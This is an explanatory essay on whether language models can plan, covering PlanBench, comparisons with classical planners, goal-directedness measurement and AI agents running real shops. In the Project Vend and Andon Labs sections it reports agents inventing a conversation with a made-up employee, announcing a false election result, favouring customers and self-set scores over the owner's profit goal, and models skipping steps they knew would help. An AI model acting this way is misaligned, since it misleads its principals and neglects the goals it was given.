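The claim that language models cannot plan owes much to the group around Subbarao Kambhampati at Arizona State University, which created PlanBench. The group reported its early results in a paper by Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, and tested newer models the following year in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024). The table gives the number of problems solved out of 600, with no solved example in the prompt:

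| System | Plain names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |
| Fast Downward (a planning program) | 600 | 600 |

People found the plain problems fairly easy. Valmeekam and colleagues gave 50 volunteers one problem each, and 39 produced a valid plan. Of those plans, 35 were optimal, although the task did not require it.

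OpenAI's o1-preview was an early "reasoning model", which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In their 2024 paper, Valmeekam and colleagues described ordinary language models as "approximate retrievers" but thought o1 might be an approximate reasoner. It solved only about 24% of 110 larger problems, which had six to twenty blocks and needed at least twenty actions. Given 100 problems with impossible goals, it correctly identified 27 as unsolvable but wrote full plans that could not work for 54. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found that o1 also lost accuracy when problems about moving packages by truck and aeroplane were disguised.

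### Language models against planning programs

These results are now out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared newer models with planning programs on much harder problems. A 2026 revision covers 360 new problems of eight kinds, including block-stacking, Sokoban and running a lift. Some of the block-stacking problems have hundreds of blocks and need plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each model had one attempt at each problem and could not use other software. VAL checked the answers. The planning programs had half an hour per problem.

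| System | Plain names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |

LAMA is a planner often used for comparison, and Scorpion Maidu won the 2023 competition for planners that need only find a valid plan. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat both when the problems used plain names and nearly matched Scorpion Maidu when they used random ones. It solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners, compared with Scorpion Maidu's 30, but only 16 of the 45 about coordinating planetary rovers, compared with Scorpion Maidu's 31. It also used far more computing power.

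Gemini 3 Pro often failed to find optimal plans when researchers at Google DeepMind tested it on block-stacking in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026). When the model had to collect many blocks from separate towers, it found a valid plan for about 58% of the problems and an optimal plan for only 21%. When each tower held two of the wanted blocks, the share with optimal plans fell to 10%, and the valid plans typically had costs 25–35% above the optimum. The paper's conclusion that the model tracks the optimal cost "with near-perfect precision" is stronger than these figures support.

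The main problems were also unusually easy to solve optimally. Each tower held at most one wanted block, so a planner could dig out the blocks one by one and stack them in order, and Bohnet and colleagues could calculate the optimal cost with a short formula. The planning programs did badly by comparison, but they had only 60 seconds per problem.

Other recent tests show that planning remains difficult for language models. *MindTopo* (2026) tests reasoning about topological relations such as connection and enclosure. The best-performing model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged about 60% on reasoning tasks and 50% on planning tasks. It scored 82% on the easy planning tasks, while people scored almost 100%.

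One possible explanation for such uneven results is that planning draws on more than one ability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave 1,040 questions of eight types to open models with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The pattern of right and wrong answers fitted a model with two separate abilities:

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

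- p is the probability of a correct answer.
- θ₁ (theta) is the system's skill at judging which actions are possible now and what they would change.
- θ₂ is its skill at judging which situations it could ever reach, and which facts every successful plan must make true along the way.
- b₁ and b₂ are the difficulty of the question in each respect.
- σ (sigma) converts the difference between skill and difficulty into a probability.

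Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A system with a 90% chance of getting the first part right and a 20% chance of getting the second right answers correctly 18% of the time. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but did little for the second. If that also holds for the largest models, which Huang and colleagues did not test, a system could become very good at predicting the next step and still have trouble predicting where a whole plan leads.

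### What "cannot plan" might mean

Someone who says that language models cannot plan may mean that the models produce invalid plans, retrieve familiar plans instead of working out new ones, or form no plans at all. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

PlanBench scores most directly measure whether plans are valid. Most of GPT-4's plans were invalid, but that is no longer true of the best models on the same kind of problem. Still, no language model guarantees a valid plan, which is a serious drawback if a wrong plan could hurt someone. Under the criterion, an invalid plan still counts as a plan. The 2024 paper describes a planning problem as one where an agent must "formulate a course of action to achieve a goal", and it then measures whether the result works.

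GPT-4's failures also followed a pattern. Valmeekam and colleagues marked its plans again, ignoring the conditions that must hold before each action and any facts that an action makes false. On the Sussman anomaly, for example, this marking would accept a plan that puts A on B while C is still on top of A. About 39% of GPT-4's plans still failed, compared with about 65% under the full rules. So roughly a quarter of all its plans contained actions that would produce the goal but broke the rules.

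They also gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a planning program that starts from a faulty plan and repairs it. On plain block-stacking, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plan, 15.8 from an empty plan, and 20.1 from a random plan of the same length. Even GPT-4's faulty plans were therefore closer to a solution than chance would make them, which supports at least the loosest reading of "formulate", under which it is enough for behaviour to tend toward a goal. When the names were disguised, GPT-4's plans were no better than an empty plan as starting points, but they were still better than random ones.

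The disguised problems mainly test retrieval. If a model solves 210 problems but only one after someone changes the names, its success must have depended on the names. Valmeekam and colleagues also told GPT-4 what each disguised word meant. A model that could both translate and plan should then have done about as well as on the plain problems, but GPT-4 solved only 10% of the disguised ones.

A system can depend on familiar names and still plan. GPT-4 may have used what it had learned about blocks and hands to predict what each action would do, and lost that ability when the words changed. A chess player who gets confused when somebody swaps the names of the pieces has a fragile skill, but she still plans her moves in an ordinary game. It would also help to know how well people plan with substitute names like "attack" and "harmony", but the volunteers in the 2023 study worked only on problems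 with the ordinary names.

The retrieval argument is much weaker for the newest models. The 360 problems were new, so no model could have memorised complete solutions to them. Even with random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified block-stacking, Sokoban and two other kinds of problem from their structure in its written reasoning. It never identified the other four kinds, yet the number it solved fell only from 141 with plain names to 134 with random ones. The total for the four kinds it recognised also fell by seven, from 104 to 97. If recognition explained its success, random names should have lowered its score more on the kinds it did not recognise.

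A model can also retrieve a method instead of a plan. Corrêa and colleagues report that Gemini often solved block-stacking problems by putting every block on the table and building the towers from scratch. The model probably learned this well-known method from text, but it still has to work out which block to move next in a situation it has never seen. Few people would deny that a cook who makes a stew by the usual method, using whatever is in the kitchen, is planning a meal.

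Test scores can't settle the claim that language models form no plans at all, because a validator checks the answer and not how the model reached it. The written reasoning provides some evidence. In one of the traces that Bohnet and colleagues print, Gemini 3 Pro lists the blocks on top of the one it needs, works out a sequence for removing them, and checks it against the starting position. When its plans succeeded, it also used about 47 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning for each step of the optimal plan. A model that tracked the blocks one action at a time would produce this pattern. If that is what happened, Gemini meets most of the third reading, on which a system composes courses of action and compares their predicted results.

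The traces are only summaries, and Bohnet and colleagues can't rule out that the model was repeating a pattern instead of tracking the blocks. A trace also doesn't establish that the reasoning determined the answer. A model's written output may also leave out information that the model has. Huang and colleagues trained simple probes to judge from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was valid. The probes were right 66% of the time, while the models' stated judgements were right only 50% of the time, so some of the information apparently did not reach the models' answers.

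### A business plan on request

A system can write a valid plan without being an agent in every sense. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) asks which AI systems might seek power over people. He imagines giving a model like GPT-3, which continues whatever text it receives, a prompt that announces "an excellent business plan". The model may well write one, but Carlsmith says that this alone doesn't make it an agentic planner, because it doesn't produce the plan in order to choose outputs that promote its own objectives.

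For Carlsmith, an agentic planner makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. His typical example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. He treats this separately from advanced capability, which means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. (A third property, strategic awareness, concerns whether a system's model of the world covers what it could gain from power.)

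Each property can occur without the other. AlphaGo counts as an agentic planner, although skill at Go gives nobody much power. Translating languages and classifying proteins do not seem to require agentic planning, at least at the performance levels Carlsmith knew in 2021. Thermostats, bottle caps and robots that twitch at random are not agentic planners. Carlsmith was unsure about AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, because it might carry out long, flexible strategies without representing their long-term results.

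His definition of agentic planning sets no standard of quality. A system qualifies if it does something close enough to using a model of the world to choose actions for their outcomes that an observer can predict its behaviour on that basis. This probably implies a very low minimum like Cherniak's, since an observer can't use a system's objectives to predict choices that have no connection with them. Above that minimum, an agentic planner can plan badly. A system that thinks up a terrible business plan and pursues it qualifies, but only writing an excellent plan on request isn't enough.

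The criterion is less strict than this in that it does not require a system to carry out its plans. STRIPS did not move the robot itself, and somebody else chose its goals. Carlsmith also allows that a system may not have objectives until somebody gives it a task, and that a system that can only answer questions can be an agentic planner.

Which reading a model meets therefore depends on how it produced the business plan. A model that considers several businesses, predicts the profits of each and recommends the best meets the third reading, like a consultant who plans a client's bakery without caring about bread. A model that strings together phrases common in business plans may meet only the loosest reading, even if its text is identical. PlanBench at least checks whether each step would work. Valmeekam and colleagues complained that many supposed examples of planning by language models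 were things like wedding plans, for which people accept anything that sounds plausible.

Some researchers prefer a graded account of agency to a yes-or-no definition. One account from 2020 lists six traits, each of which comes in degrees:

- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and affects it.
- Planning: it considers a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones.
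- Consequentialism: it chooses among them by the value of their outcomes.
- Scale: its choices take account of effects that are distant in space or time.
- Coherence: its parts work together to carry out the plan that it judges best.
- Flexibility: it changes its plans when circumstances change.

On this account, a calculator probably has none of the six, and a satellite navigator has a little consequentialism because it sends drivers around traffic. A language model that solves block-stacking problems by comparing sequences of moves would rate fairly high on planning and consequentialism within the puzzle, even with no self-awareness and no interest in anything beyond the blocks. The criterion concerns only planning and consequentialism, while Carlsmith's worries about power also depend on something like scale.

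None of the traits requires correct plans. The planning trait depends on how many courses of action a system considers and how long they are, so a system could rate highly and still choose badly because its predictions were wrong. A bad planner can therefore fare better under the graded account than on a test.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Carlsmith also mentions the possibility that a text-predicting model might do something like agentic planning while producing its text, without the text showing it. The model would then be planning its own words rather than a client's business or the arrangement of a user's blocks.

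Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported an example in 2025. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers examined the network just before it began the second line and found that it already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings, so it had not left the rhyme until the last word.

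They then altered those representations. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme. The earlier words also changed to lead up to the new ending, so the representation of the chosen word was influencing the line and was not just correlated with it. Bush and colleagues obtained the same kind of evidence by writing new routes into the Sokoban network.

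The result fits the second reading well, since the model chooses its words based on an ending that it represents in advance. It also supplies the causal link that the fourth reading requires and that test scores and written reasoning lack. There is less evidence that the model compares options. Two candidate endings were present at once, but this doesn't establish that the model predicted the line each would lead to and preferred one. Of the three conditions that Bush and colleagues set for planning, evaluation is again the hardest to confirm. A couplet is also a very short task, and results from one model writing rhymes can't establish how often language models plan this way.

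The line that ended in "green" did not rhyme because the model followed the ending the researchers had given it. A test that scored only the rhyme would not have shown this.

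## Trying and succeeding measured apart in language-model agents

The Claude model whose line ended in "green" could rhyme, so its failed couplet didn't show that it lacked the ability. Results can also mislead when nobody interferes with the model. A model may be able to do every part of a task and still do the whole task badly because it doesn't use its abilities.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure this gap. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Trying here means using the abilities one has and implies nothing about feelings. A purely behavioural score like the one for the mouse can fall because an agent is less able or because it tries less, so they compare each model's performance with what that model could have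 done.

### From the parts of a task to the whole

In the simplest task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure any block as often as it likes. The readings are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, a single reading is typically off by about 0.8 cm, the average of four readings by 0.4 cm, and the average of sixteen by 0.2 cm, so a careful model measures each block several times.

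The calculation has four steps:

1. Give the model only the measuring part of the task, and record how far its estimates are from the true heights.
2. Simulate a model that measures this well during the whole task. The simulation adds a randomly chosen error from those records to each block's true height, picks the two blocks that then look tallest, and notes how tall their tower really is. The average over 10,000 repetitions is what the model should achieve if it uses its ability fully.
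3. Calculate the average height of a tower made from two random blocks.
4. Let the model do the whole task, and compare its towers with both averages.

The score is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (full-ability result − random result)

A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, 0 means it performs at chance, and a negative score means it does worse. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated its abilities.

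In an invented example, three blocks are 10, 8 and 6 cm high. The possible two-block towers are 18, 16 and 14 cm high, and choosing among them at random gives 16 cm on average.

| Invented model | Full-ability result | Actual result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.8 cm | 17.0 cm | 1.0 / 1.8 = 0.56 |
| B | 16.8 cm | 16.8 cm | 0.8 / 0.8 = 1 |

Model A builds taller towers than Model B but gets only about half the benefit its measuring skill could give. Model B measures badly but does as well as its measurements allow.

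Another task comes closer to planning. The model learns the blocks' heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible. There are three possible arrangements with three blocks, seven with four and fifteen with five. Everitt and colleagues separately test how many arrangements the model can think of, how accurately it calculates the resulting heights, and whether it picks the best arrangement from a list. These abilities match almost exactly the parts of the third reading of "formulate", which are composing courses of action, predicting their results and comparing them.

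A third task also requires the model to build the towers, while random actions replace 20% of its own and irrelevant Wikipedia text sometimes interrupts it. The last task combines everything, so the model must also measure the blocks.

### What the models did

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Even they seemed to score somewhat below 1 on the two tasks that involved measuring, although the difference was too small to be certain. Several models got full scores on the task of dividing the blocks on paper.

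The clearest sign of low effort was that every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. The resulting towers were worse than they could have been.

The scores depended on more than performance. No model built the towers perfectly in the third task, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high because they carried out their plans about as well as they had in the separate test. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at carrying out a given plan but did no better than the others on the whole task, so they scored lower.

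Long conversations can make language models less accurate, which might explain the decline even if the models were not lacking effort. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts of the task one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length did not fully explain the decline.

Gemini 2.0 Flash built slightly taller towers when instructed to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter. The effect was largest with five blocks. Everitt and colleagues write that the encouraged model remained far below its full ability, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the same model came close to a full score on this task. They tried these prompts on only one model and one task.

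They also claim that goal-directedness is fairly stable, because the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. In a further test, a tower collapsed while the model was building it, and the model could give up or start again. The ranking was similar except for the Gemini models, which made up three of the eight. All the tasks involved blocks, so the results are weak evidence of a general trait.

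### Low effort, low ability or another goal?

The method assumes that a model uses its full ability on the separate parts. If it is careless there too, its low effort will look like low ability. Suppose the invented model B could have reached 17.8 cm but took too few readings in both tests. Its score should be 0.8/1.8, or 0.44, but the method would give it 1. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks need less goal-directedness than long ones, and the drop in measurements supports this assumption. But the drop shows only that models try less on the whole task than on its parts, so it can't reveal carelessness that affects both equally.

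A low score can also come from bad planning. A model might measure, calculate and stack well but not see how the steps fit together, and the formula would count the resulting failure as a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this. They read the models' written reasoning and found that the models nearly always had the right general approach, although on three of the tasks all of them needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The hint matters for the criterion because the stricter readings require comparing alternatives.

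The most basic objection is that the model may never have adopted the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues measure effort only toward that goal, and they note that developers may have trained models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that aims to finish quickly and build a reasonable tower is right to measure each block once. On Newell's view, saving effort is just another goal, so one could redescribe every case of low effort as pursuit of that goal.

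Looking inside a model might help separate trying from succeeding. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* uses probes to look for information about the goal before and after the model reasons. Finding that information would not be enough to show that the model is trying to reach the goal, because a model can represent a goal without pursuing it. In the paper's behavioural tests, irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected what the agent did.

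The written reasoning sometimes makes the cause of a failure fairly clear. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Flash had three blocks that measured about 6, 8 and 6 cm. Stacking the two 6 cm blocks would have made the shorter of the two towers 8 cm tall, but the model decided to pair the 8 cm block with a 6 cm one, which left the shorter tower at only 6 cm. It later tried to pick up a block that had another on top of it. This is bad planning, however hard the model was trying. In another run, a model planned well, correctly working out which two blocks belonged together, but stacked the wrong ones after an interruption.

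### A Claude model runs a shop

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real businesses, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, an experiment described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model was instructed to make a profit by stocking popular products, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and exchange messages with customers. Humans did the physical work.

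The agent, which the staff called Claudius, did form plans. It found two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that an employee wanted, and when another employee suggested taking advance orders, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service. After someone asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, it started a line of "specialty metal items". It bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, which caused the shop's steepest loss. It also gave a discount to almost anyone who argued for one, and sometimes gave goods away.

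Some of the errors were of knowledge. For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It also claimed to have discussed restocking with an Andon Labs employee it had made up.

Others look like planning errors. Claudius offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount although nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees. It kept charging $3 for a soft drink that was free from a neighboring refrigerator, even after a customer pointed this out.

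When an employee questioned the discounts, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It could evidently produce a better plan, but it did not keep to that plan or to its goal.

Some errors fit more than one group. Claudius set prices for the cubes without knowing what they cost, but only because it hadn't used its search tool to find out. The models that could have measured the blocks again but didn't made a similar error. When a customer offered Claudius $100 for six cans of a Scottish drink that cost about $15 online, it only said it would keep the request in mind. It may have missed the chance to profit, or it may have noticed the chance and failed to act.

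Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to please customers. If so, Claudius may have tried hard at a goal other than profit. The same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was one of the two highest scorers in Everitt and colleagues' tests. The shop's results suggest that a high score with blocks may not carry over to work where other people want something different. They don't refute the measure, since nobody tested the model separately on each part of shopkeeping.

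### The fifty-thousand-dollar discount

A later incident gives better evidence that the ability was there. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines run by language models. One agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, sold $50 of store credit for $1 during a "happy hour". A customer bought a thousand of these credits, worth $50,000, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 price from that credit. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. At a customer's request, it was adding scores for "trust" and "business" to every message, and Andon Labs thought it was pursuing high scores rather than profits.

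When someone asked whether the happy hour was financially viable, the agent reported that the goods would cost about $493,000 and bring in $40, and it eventually cancelled orders. So it could recognise the problem when prompted. Andon Labs also found that reminding agents of the profit goal generally helped, much as encouragement helped in the block tests. But nobody ran a controlled comparison, and a reminder can supply a missing step in a plan as well as prompt more effort. Andon Labs thought the agents handled small tasks well but struggled with long-term planning and general judgement.

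### Changes in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop run by Claudius did much better in its second phase, with few weeks of losses by the end. The agent ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and had better tools. It could now always see what it had paid for each item, which addressed a gap in its knowledge. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before answering requests. This mostly made the agent use an ability it already had, and Anthropic considered it one of the most effective changes.

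Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to keep Claudius focused on profit. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them, and refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same model, so they shared many weaknesses. So many things changed at once that no one can tell how much of the improvement came from better planning.

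Errors of each kind remained. Both agents were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them about a 1958 law that bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius proposed to message the thieves and demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. The precondition of its first action was false, in the terms of a block-stacking planner. During a vote on what to call the chief executive, someone suggested "Big Mihir", after a colleague, and Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected to the job.

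### A store and a café in 2026

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Luna used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had to spend less than $100,000 and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, logo and interior design and hired two people, while the founders helped with the lease and permits. But it scheduled nobody to work on opening day and had to get one of the employees to come in at the last minute.

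Luna ordered too many kinds of scented candle, and the shop lost about $13,000 early on, according to *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a report on the Ukrainian site bzh.life that draws on Bloomberg. Luna calculated that it needed about $500 a day to break even. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) puts the rent alone at $7,500 a month, or about $250 a day. If the $500 refers to sales, it looks too low to cover wages and stock as well.

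In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written and that someone had to remind it. This resembles the return of the discount codes, though the likely cause here is poor memory rather than a tendency to please. In September the shop was still "losing money fast", according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

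The losses are poor evidence of bad planning. The founders never expected the shop to make much money, and an experienced manager might also have lost money with that rent. Everitt and colleagues' method would compare Luna's results with what its abilities made possible, but nobody has measured what was possible for a shop. Luna clearly had some representation of the goal. *On Running a Real Business*, a statement in Luna's name, acknowledges that curiosity about AI will not sustain a three-year lease, but being able to write this does not show that the goal governed Luna's decisions.

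Mona, the agent at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, is a clearer example of trying and failing. It runs on Google's Gemini, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona ordered 22.5 kg of tinned ones for the fresh sandwiches. In both cases, the agent kept the goal, learned of an obstacle and responded with a plan that would not work.

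### Which of them are bad planners?

The criterion should include cases like Mona's eggs, in which the agent produced new but bad courses of action for the sake of a goal. This is good evidence for the second reading of "formulate", on which a system selects actions by reference to a represented goal. We don't know whether Mona also compared the predicted results of several options.

Gemini 1.5 Pro took single measurements even though it had identified a better course of action, so its poor towers are weak evidence of how well it can plan. It still meets the criterion, because it worked out a way to build towers from the measurements it had. An agent that gives away its stock to please customers may be planning well, but for a goal that its owner did not set. It also meets the criterion, which does not require the goal to be the owner's.

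A system that could plan but never did would be harder to classify. The block-stacking planner that gives up on one problem still counts as AI because it plans for others, and by the same reasoning, so would a model that only sometimes tries to plan. A model that never tries would not obviously count, because the criterion requires a system to actually formulate actions.

The goal-directedness score can't settle these cases by itself, because a system can get a full score without planning. A program that always measures each block once and stacks the two with the highest readings scores about 1, because its measurements are no more accurate in the separate test than in the whole task. A system whose abilities are no better than chance gets no score, because its full-ability result equals the random result and the formula divides by zero.
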